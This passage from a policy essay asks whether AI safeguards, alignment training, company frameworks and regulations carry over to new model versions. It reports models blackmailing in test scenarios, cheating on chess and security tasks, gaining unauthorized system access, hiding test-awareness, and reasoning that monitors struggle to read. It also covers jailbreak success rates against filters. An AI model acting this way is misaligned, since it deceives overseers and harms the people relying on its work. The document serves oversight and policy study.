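Showing the model thousands of examples of good conduct in almost the same situation barely helped, but examples that included good reasons worked much better. In the advice conversations, the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it. These conversations were the least like the test, yet they matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the material. Their quality mattered a lot, as misbehaviour went back up to 19 per cent when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a published statement of how Claude should act and why.

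Anthropic trained two of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on imitations of the traps, and Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training instead. Anthropic reports that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward has a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's own score is somewhat weaker evidence of good behaviour, because the model had practised on similar scenarios.

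Later training could also weaken good behaviour. To check this, Kutasov and colleagues gave several small models different early training and then put them all through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. Models that had first read documents about the constitution kept their advantage throughout. This is encouraging, but the practice tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, so both stages encouraged the same thing. The researchers say their methods may not stop a model from learning to cheat if its practice tasks reward cheating.

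Other work suggests that methods for training safe behaviour carry over better than the behaviour itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train out ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had practised on. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Next year's model may differ in design and abilities as well as size, but a developer could at least start from a method that worked before.

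The same alignment training can still produce different results on different base models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how an AI should behave, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values. Developers change the training text with every new base model, so reusing the same alignment examples does not guarantee the same character.

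Jack Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, is less hopeful about this kind of training than his colleagues' results might suggest. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His view is compatible with those results, because Kutasov and colleagues found a few methods that carried over well after trying many that did not, and they tested mostly small and medium-sized models.

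### The same tests on successive models

Several organisations have now run the same test on more than one version of a model, which is the most direct way to see whether good behaviour persists. Most of these tests measure cheating, where a model reaches its goal by breaking the task's rules.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Chess against an unbeatable opponent | o1-preview: 36% | o3: 88% |
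| UK security tasks | GPT-5.4: 14.1% | GPT-5.5: 11.4%, then GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6% |
| Gray Swan's office and software tasks | Claude Opus 5: 14.1% | Claude Opus 5.5: 4.1% |
| Gray Swan's office and software tasks | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0% |

Palisade Research tested models by telling them to beat a chess program far stronger than they were. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, reports that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36 per cent of its 123 runs. The later o3 hacked it in 88 per cent, for example by editing the file that stored the board, and never won a fair game. The newer model was much worse on this measure, although a game that nobody can win honestly puts unusual pressure on a model to cheat.

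The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found almost no change in how often three OpenAI models cheated on security puzzles. The puzzles had clear limits, and a run counted as cheating if the model searched for published answers, attacked a system outside the task or probed the scoring software. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the counts as 67, 54 and 60 runs out of 475, differences that could easily be chance. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in the study cheated, including two from Anthropic, and that most would not admit it when asked. The institute thought that cheating depended heavily on how a company trained its model, not just on how capable the model was.

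The latest figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026. Gray Swan runs the same tests on each new release and keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the cheating test, which has 25 scenarios. Each scenario has variants, which Gray Swan repeats five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without telling anyone.

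Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 give the fairest comparison because they belong to the same product line. The fall from 14.1 to 4.1 per cent is probably real, since the upper margin of error for Opus 5.5 is only 7.8 per cent. The much larger gap between the two Google models is harder to interpret. Flash models are Google's smaller, cheaper tier, so part of the gap may come from comparing different kinds of model. Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon, released six days apart, also differ a good deal, cheating in 18.6 and 8.0 per cent of runs respectively.

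A good result on one hazard does not carry over to others either. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the first seven places for cheating, but Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting instructions hidden in the material they read. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself and sells private ones to AI developers under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

In these tests, one successor was much worse than its predecessor, two were about the same and one was clearly better. A hospital or bank that has checked one version can't assume anything about the next one from its name.

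### Filters and monitors

A filter is separate software, often a smaller AI model, that reads a user's request or the main model's answer and blocks it if it looks dangerous. Filters work on text, so it doesn't much matter which model wrote the text. This makes them the easiest AI safeguard to carry from one version to the next, and Anthropic's stricter protections of 2025 are the best-documented example.

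Anthropic sorts its protections into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the containment levels for biology laboratories. Level 3 (ASL-3) was for models that could substantially help someone with basic technical training to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections before it knew whether the model needed them. Anthropic had been able to rule out this danger in tests of every earlier model, but not in tests of Opus 4. It said acting early would let it learn from experience and improve the protections.

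Anthropic could act early because the main component of its ASL-3 safeguards already existed. In January 2025, its researchers had published a method for training filters on examples that an AI model generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden subjects. In their tests, the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) from 86 to 4.4 per cent, but increased computation by about 24 per cent. ASL-3 added other measures, including rewards for people who reported successful jailbreaks and stronger security against theft of the model's parameters.

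Anthropic kept these protections for later models that it judged capable enough to need them. Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 all had ASL-3 protections. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from October 2025, was released under the less demanding ASL-2. Because Anthropic decides again for each model, the protections carry over reliably only if the tests behind each decision are reliable.

Anthropic also replaced the filters themselves. In January 2026, its researchers described a version that added only about 1 per cent to the computation required. Part of the reduction came from probes, small detectors that check the calculations the main model has already made for signs of danger. Those calculations differ from model to model, which makes the new filter slightly less portable than the old one. Engineers have to train new probes for each model, but they can reuse the list of forbidden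 subjects and the method for generating examples.

The UK AI Security Institute has found that some companies' safeguards have become much harder to defeat, although its testers have still found ways around every system they examined. According to Gray Swan, a single attempt to get help with biological weapons broke the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9 per cent of the time on average, and those of Gemini 4 Neon 6.2 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made twenty would have about a 45 per cent chance of breaking Astra's safeguards at least once, and about a 72 per cent chance of breaking Neon's. Real attempts are not independent, but Faisal reports that Gray Swan found these safeguards weaker under sustained pressure.

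Filters also cover only the harms their designers had in mind. Claude Opus 4 was the first model with ASL-3 protections, and its filters were designed to detect help with weapons, not blackmail. The model resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of runs.

Safeguards give no protection when they are switched off. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Evaluators had deliberately run the models without their security filters to see what they could do, and a mistake in the test environment had left them connected to the internet. Their training was the only safeguard left inside the models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit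 of a narrow task. Both faults had persisted from earlier models, and Anthropic had already described them in the safety reports it published with those models.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter. A company that doubts its filters can instead limit who can use the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

Developers also monitor for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This method transfers easily to any model that writes its reasoning in plain language, but it may work less well on newer ones. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An unchanged monitor could therefore catch less misbehaviour with each new version.

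The alternative is to monitor the model's internal activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a tool that translates this activity into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model learns to describe the activity in words, and a second learns to reconstruct the activity from the description, so vague descriptions score poorly. The tool can reveal thoughts that a model doesn't write down, but because it starts from copies of one model, researchers have to train it again for the next. They trained separate versions for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Developers may have to choose between monitors that are easy to reuse and monitors that detect more.

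### Tests that models outgrow

Rerunning an old test on a new model is easy, but the result may no longer be informative. Anthropic's safety report for Claude Opus 4.6 described Cybench, a widely used set of hacking puzzles, as "saturated", because the model solved nearly all of them.

A model can get a high score on a test by cheating. For *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) of Dreadnode, a security company, tested 22 models on 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. With ordinary instructions, 37.1 per cent of the apparent successes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. The models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Strict warnings reduced cheating overall but did not end it, and they made four models cheat more. An evaluator who missed the cheating would overestimate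 how well a model could hack and might not notice that it also broke rules.

Tests of good behaviour have a different weakness, because a model may recognise the test. *Balancing rigor and utility* reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 per cent for misalignment on one evaluation, but 8 per cent after researchers suppressed the internal activity they associated with the belief that it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

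The perfect blackmail scores warrant some caution because newer models may have read about the scenario, which Anthropic published in 2025. Kutasov and colleagues chose older models for their experiments partly because those models could not have read about it.

A company can keep the habit of testing, and the rules for when to test, from one model to the next. In METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are not yet among the most capable, the company fills in benchmark scores that would trigger more thorough tests. These scores are based on the best models of early 2024 and date quickly. The rule for repeating the thorough tests is more durable. It requires them at least every six months, and whenever a new model has had four times the effective training computation of the last one tested. Even this rule depends on the pace of releases. At the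 median lead of about seven weeks, three or four models could hold first place between six-monthly checks, though not all from the same company.

### Company frameworks

The template is one of a group of documents, usually called frontier safety policies or frameworks, that companies began to publish in 2023. They contain the if-then commitments that Karnofsky described and the tests that would trigger them. Under METR's template, a company that can't rule out a dangerous capability or put the promised safeguards in place has to stop developing and deploying the model until it can.

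A promise tied to a capability threshold should last longer than a rule about a particular model, because it applies to whichever model reaches the threshold. But someone has to think of the capability in advance. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) points out that GPT-4 was the latest public model when OpenAI released its framework in December 2023. Within about a year, evaluators reported that o1 could scheme, or pursue hidden goals against its developer's wishes, which the framework did not cover.

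Pistillo also collects other researchers' complaints about the frameworks. Key terms were so vague that two honest people could disagree about whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon. The frameworks had no clear schedule for updates, and outsiders could not check whether companies were following them. Pistillo wanted standards bodies to define a common list of simpler abilities that come before the dangerous ones, and companies to write a structured argument that each system was safe.

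Companies did revise their frameworks, in both directions.

| Date | Company | Added or strengthened | Weakened or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | First framework, with a promise to pause if safeguards were not ready | – |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | First framework, with four risk categories | – |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | First framework | – |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Written reports on capabilities and safeguards | Promise to define the next safety level before training a level 3 model |
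| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Recommended security levels, and an approach to deceptive models | Follow-through may depend on what other companies do |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Reports on whether safeguards are sufficient | Persuasion as a risk category, and strict requirements if a rival takes more risk |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | – | Level 3 security against some insiders |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Harmful manipulation as a risk, and safety reviews before some internal uses | – |
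| February 2026 | Anthropic | Regular risk reports, some outside review and published safety goals | Promise to pause whatever competitors do |

The most important loss was Anthropic's promise, made in its first framework, to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. That promise made the framework more than a statement of good intentions, and it lasted 29 months. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped while its competitors kept going. The company also argued that the science of testing was less clear-cut than it had hoped, and that a single company probably could not achieve some of the security it had promised for later levels. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

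Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, liked the new emphasis on openness. But he worried that without firm thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. He also took the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities.

Karnofsky's advice to release rough policies and revise them allows for this kind of change, and he defended the new version, having joined Anthropic by then. The revision was probably partly a correction and partly a retreat. Kaplan justified it mainly by the disadvantages of keeping the promise, which critics could have predicted in 2023, rather than by new evidence that the danger was smaller. Similarly, the scientists bound by the international guideline on embryo research dropped its 14-day limit five years after the limit first became inconvenient.

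In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework and removed persuasion from the risks it tests for. The company said it would handle that risk through its usage rules and by investigating misuse. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but promised to announce any such change publicly and to stay more cautious than that developer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company had also dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned versions of its models and left this off its list of changes.

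OpenAI has kept the structure it chose then. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published nineteen months later, still sorts dangers into biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with "High" and "Critical" levels of capability. OpenAI first treated a model as High for biology in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent. It turned on the extra safeguards as a precaution, without definite evidence that the model had reached that level, as Anthropic had done two months before.

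The parts of the three companies' frameworks that lasted were mostly procedures: risk categories, pre-release tests, and written reports. These stayed in place through many models and triggered real safeguards in 2025. The companies first dropped the parts that could have forced one of them to fall behind its competitors.

### Whether companies kept their promises

The most systematic check of voluntary AI commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani. Starting in July 2023, sixteen companies made eight promises to the US government, including outside testing and protecting their models from theft. Wang and her colleagues scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83 per cent. The average for protecting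 model parameters was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero.

Those scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A company with good security may prefer not to describe it to potential thieves. Still, the public can't rely on a promise that nobody outside the company can check.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris the following February. Several more signed later. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks at the end of 2025, so the promise had an effect, but not on every company. Elon Musk's company xAI had a draft at the Paris summit and said it would finish it within three months, but took six.

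Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until some weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them. It had called the March release experimental, and it counted its duty to report from when the model later became generally available. Because leads were short, a delay like this could cover much of the period when the report was most useful.

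Promises of money or computing power are easier to check, at least for insiders. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Less than a year later, it disbanded the team. *Fortune* reported that the team had never received that share, and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more.

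In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not always used the best techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed little risk. They were minor, and outsiders probably would not have found them.

Laws now require some developers to publish frameworks and follow them, but a company can still usually rewrite its own. Compliance can therefore overstate how well safeguards last, because a company that weakens a commitment before breaking it still counts as compliant. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before announcing that it had met it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, noticed that the revised standard no longer required protection against theft by many employees who already had access to systems that handle the model's parameters.

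## Rules designed to cover versions that do not yet exist

Anthropic could narrow its own security standard because nobody outside the company had to agree. A detailed statute has the opposite weakness, because only a legislature can amend it, and that may take years. Regulators have tried several kinds of rule that fall between the two. Some approve a method for changing a product along with the product itself, and others place a duty on the developer that applies to its future products.

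### Changes approved in advance

The FDA normally judges a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A maker has to apply again before changing the device significantly. This process suits a hip implant better than it suits software that its maker retrains every few months.

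The FDA therefore lets makers include some future changes in their application for a device, in a document called a predetermined change control plan. The first plans emerged as early as 2020, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave them a firm legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A maker no longer needs a new application for a change that follows an approved plan. The FDA's current guidance on plans for AI devices dates from August 2025.

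The previous edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), sets out the three parts of a plan. In the first, the maker lists the specific changes it intends to make. In the second, it explains how it will collect data and retrain, test and release the software, and what results each change must achieve. In the third, it weighs the risks and benefits of the changes and explains how it will limit the risks.

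Fibresolve, a program that looks for a lung-scarring disease in chest scans, has been through the whole process. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for its maker, Imvaria, describe its first update in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. Version 1, which the FDA authorised in 2024, used only the scan. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity.

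The plan required version 2 to meet the same minimum standards as version 1 and to be no more than ten percentage points worse at either finding the disease or ruling it out. The researchers ran both versions on scans from the same 300 patients. Imvaria had not used any of these patients' scans in training.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the program identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
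| Patients without it whom the program cleared | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed comfortably, though the intervals are too wide to show that it is better. Twenty-nine of the patients had no lung-capacity measurement, and for them the new system falls back on version 1. Neither version is much use for patients whose lungs still work well, as each found only 11.8 per cent of the cases in that group.

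Ten points is a generous margin for a program that finds fewer than half of all cases. If makers compared each update only with the one before, small declines could also add up over a series of versions, as small differences did in the chain of hip implants. The FDA has partly addressed this. In one of its model plans, the maker compares every update with the original device. A competitor seeking clearance by equivalence must also compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not with one the maker has since changed under a plan. But a maker that tests many updates on the same 300 patients may still end up choosing versions that happen to suit those patients.

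Once the FDA has approved a plan, the maker decides whether a change fits it and keeps the records. The FDA does not check the results before release. But a maker that departs from its plan is generally selling the device illegally, and the agency can seize the product or go to court.

The FDA shows the limits of a plan with a hypothetical program that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the program to reduce false alarms, as long as it still catches nearly as many emergencies. After retraining, the maker discovers that the program can also predict instability before it starts. The maker needs a new review before offering this feature, because the plan included no method for testing predictions. Requiring a review seems right, but it means a plan covers only the improvements its maker foresaw. Developers of large AI models often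 discover new abilities after training.

Few makers have used the option. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports a count by Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis. Of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, only 43 (5.4 per cent) had a plan. They called this a missed opportunity and suspected barriers that nobody has identified yet. Some makers may not be planning large changes.

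### When another company changes the model

Change plans work best when the maker controls its own software. Many products that use generative AI will depend on a model from a company like Google or OpenAI, which can change or withdraw it. For example, the maker of a medical product built on Gemini 4 Argon would have had only two weeks' notice to repeat its safety tests on the replacement model.

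According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device as of June 2026. In a discussion paper published in August, the FDA asked how device makers should detect and respond to changes in another company's model. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. The FDA also suggested that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential information about their models, which device makers could cite in their own applications.

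The most far-reaching question in the paper is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists forms this monitoring could take, such as repeating the original tests at intervals or having clinicians review a sample of answers. Lenz, in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), writes that the agency has suggested this trade before but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it. She adds that the agency's quality rules require new checks when a maker changes the design, but the performance of a generative AI product can drift without a design change.

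The discussion paper does not change FDA policy, and Covington warns that formal policy could be years away. Regulators elsewhere are taking up the idea of a change plan. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for agencies that want to adopt such plans. The European AI Act also requires no new assessment for changes that a provider defined in advance, although *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

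### Approving the way a carmaker sends updates

UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, covers vehicle software updates. The European Union has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. Officials inspect the manufacturer's system for producing and distributing updates rather than reviewing every update. If they are satisfied, they issue a certificate that lasts up to three years.

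The manufacturer has to know which software each vehicle is running and check that an update will work with the vehicle's other parts. It must assess whether the update affects anything that officials approved, such as the brakes. If it does, the manufacturer has to go back to those officials before sending the update. The vehicle must confirm that an update is genuine. If a wireless update fails, the vehicle must return to the earlier software or put itself into a safe state.

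The regulation depends on the manufacturer's first assessment of an update. If the manufacturer wrongly decides that the update has no effect on the brakes, officials may never hear about it, much as some FAA engineers never heard that Boeing had expanded MCAS. A certified system can also correctly deliver an unsafe update, because the regulation governs how software reaches the car, and other rules cover how safely the car then drives.

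Software that affects an approved part of the vehicle can carry an identification number, which has to change when an update affects the approval. An inspector can read the number from the car. A similar number would be useful for AI, because AI models have no equivalent that outsiders can rely on. For example, Gemini 3 Pro Preview kept its name when Google gave it the ability to operate a computer.

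### Supervision that loosens with experience

Utah is testing a rule that depends on the number of patients treated. On 5 October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the stages of supervision.

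| Patients | What a doctor does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a sample each week |

The arrangement resembles the regulatory sandbox that Margan describes in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 2*, where a company tests a new product for a limited time under relaxed rules while officials watch. It also fits Collingridge's advice to choose options that are easy to correct, since the state can end the pilot and a poor choice of acne cream seldom does lasting harm.

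The thresholds are better at catching common mistakes than rare ones. If the system made a serious error with one patient in a hundred, there would be a 37 per cent chance of seeing no such error in the first 100 patients, but the first 500 would almost certainly reveal it. An error that affects one patient in a thousand would have about a 61 per cent chance of not appearing in the first 500. That risk may be acceptable for acne, but a state that extended the scheme to drugs that can kill would need much higher thresholds.

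Five hundred successful prescriptions are evidence only about the model that wrote them. If Nolla Health switched to a new model at the 501st patient, doctors would check only a weekly sample of its work, unless the state restarted the count. Such a rule should specify which changes send the company back to the first stage.

### A treaty that countries can tighten

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 began weak and became strict. It limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the CFCs used in refrigerators and spray cans. The original agreement required developed countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. When countries negotiated it, scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the ozone hole over Antarctica.

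The negotiators expected to learn more, so they included a procedure for adjusting the limits. Expert panels review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. The member countries can then tighten the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority with enough support from both developed and developing countries can bind them all. An adjustment takes effect six months after the UN formally notifies governments, and national parliaments do not have to ratify it.

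In 1990 the members used this procedure to replace the treaty's 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. Two years later they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to the start of 1996.

The fast procedure applies only to chemicals already on the treaty's list. To add a new one, the members have to amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. This mattered because industry replaced CFCs with other chemicals that were also harmful. HCFCs damage the ozone layer less than CFCs do, and the members added them in 1992. HFCs barely affect the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and the members did not add them until 2016.

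AI regulators could face the same difficulty. The European Commission can change the AI Act's training threshold without new legislation, which helps if developers learn to do more with less training. A danger that depends little on how much computation a model uses might still require a new law.

The adjustments also benefited from conditions that AI rules may lack. Only a few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, substitutes became available quickly, and from 1990 a fund paid for developing countries to switch. Negotiators could state the limits in tonnes, while nobody has an equally simple unit for the danger of an AI model.

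### State laws on AI developers

Three American states now regulate the companies that develop the most capable models. The duties fall on the company, so they apply to a new model as soon as it appears.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. Every covered developer must publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time it is released, and a large developer's report must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks. The law does not require official approval before release.

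New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. Developers will have 72 hours to report serious safety incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), whereas California generally allows 15 days. Fines in New York can reach $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

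The shorter deadline in New York matters because some models do not last long. Google withdrew Gemini 3.7 Flash after 56 days, and 15 days is more than a quarter of that time. Annual audits are slow by comparison, since first place could change hands about seven times between audits. An auditor can still determine whether a company did what it promised for each model, which outsiders have found very hard.

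All three laws let the company decide much of what its framework requires. Under California's 30-day rule, Anthropic would have had to explain its May 2025 change to the security standard, but it could have done so three weeks after announcing that it met the new standard. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its framework would also have no reason to object to a weak framework.

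The thresholds may also become outdated. A company with little revenue could release a dangerous model, and the training threshold has the same weakness as Europe's. California anticipated this and told its technology department to recommend new definitions every year from 2027, though the legislature would still have to adopt them.

### Laws that switch on later

In California and New York, the main duties apply whether or not anyone has found a dangerous capability. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes that legislators also pass rules now that take effect only if AI reaches a stated capability or has a stated effect on society. Some rules would have a single trigger. For example, a ban on using certain training data could take effect once models reach a set score on a benchmark. Others would work on a sliding scale, such as restrictions on access to AI tools for biological research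 that could tighten as the tools became more powerful.

He sees these laws as a way to avoid choosing between acting too early and acting too late. Legislators could write a response to each possible future instead of guessing which one is coming, and companies would know what rules to expect. He thinks AI companies' if-then commitments are a promising start but not enough, because they don't apply to every company, carry no penalties and leave private firms to decide what is safe.

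Governments have long used automatic triggers in other areas, with mixed results. Since 1970, American law has provided extra weeks of unemployment benefit when unemployment in a state rises high enough. The original trigger counted only people who were receiving benefits. By the 1980s a smaller share of unemployed people were claiming them, so the count could stay low even in a recession. Congress added an alternative measure in 1992, but it has still passed special extensions in every major recession since the programme began.

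Triggers based on AI tests would probably become outdated faster, because models quickly reach the top scores on benchmarks. Whoever runs the test can also influence whether the rule applies. A developer might avoid the methods that bring out a model's full ability, or the model might recognise the test and perform differently. Legislators could reduce these risks by having a government institute run the tests and by using several measures, any one of which could trigger the rule.

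A rule's trigger can also depend on preparations rather than danger. Margan describes "sunrise" clauses, which delay the start of a rule until certain conditions are met, as the European Commission first proposed for the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems. Whoever decides whether the conditions have been met will face pressure both to start the rule and to delay it.

### Safety cases that developers keep up to date

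Aviation and nuclear engineers often have to write a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Its three layers are a claim, evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. For an AI model, the claim might be that it cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, and the evidence might be the results of tests with novices.

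This layout helps the developer see which work to repeat for a new version. The claim and the argument may still apply, but the old test results do not. If the new results are worse, the claim may fail. That happened in effect with Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic had to rely instead on filters and security measures, which need different evidence.

In traditional safety cases, engineers assume that they know how a system works and that it will stay the same until the next planned change. Lee and colleagues explain that neither is true of modern AI, because developers discover a model's abilities after training it and another company may update the model without notice. They propose software that revises the safety case whenever someone changes or tests the system. Government bodies or accredited outsiders would check each case, and a shared registry would keep the approved versions so that auditors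 could trace changes.

A safety case can be well organised and still be wrong. In September 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case, finished the year before, had missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe. An inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. Automatic updates could make this neglect worse if they keep a safety case looking current when nobody has thought about it.

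### Who gets to decide

Each of these methods lets someone decide what the rule means for a new version, and critics object that companies or officials will abuse that discretion. Margan raises this objection to voluntary standards, which depend entirely on a company's willingness to comply. He compares them to environmental pledges that firms used to look greener than they were. If an agency decides instead, the worry is that voters did not elect its staff and the companies it regulates will lobby it. In 2024 the US Supreme Court also ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so a company now has a better chance of defeating a flexible rule in court.

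One reply is that detailed rules also leave room for judgement, which the FAA used when it excused the 737 MAX from some newer standards. Another is that legislators can take the power back. Skladany stresses that they could amend an adaptive law whenever technology or society changed. But they may be too slow to worry a company that replaces its models every few months.

It is better to give people discretion only where others can check how they use it. In 2018, scientists measuring the atmosphere reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell. The increase could be detected without any government admitting to it. The FDA's change plans offer a weaker form of this protection, because the maker must state the test and the passing result before it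 knows how the new version will perform.

AI companies' frameworks have the least protection of this kind. The company chooses the danger to test for, designs the test, decides whether the model passed and can revise the standard afterwards. The objection is therefore strongest against the state laws. Illinois's audits will help from 2028 if the auditors can see the test results and any changes the company made to its framework before a release. Legislators could go further, borrow from the FDA and require a developer to commit to its tests and passing scores before it trains the model.

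## Preparing to deploy protective uses of AI quickly

The argument's second conclusion is that people should prepare early to put new models to good use, so that defenders benefit from a new capability before attackers have it. Rules for developers limit the harm a new model can do, but they don't help anyone do this.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, makes the case for relying on the adaptation buffer, the delay before a dangerous capability becomes widespread. She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from malicious people by tracking advanced chips, guarding models' parameters and building in safeguards. Toner thinks these measures can help for a while but can't keep a capability from malicious people indefinitely.

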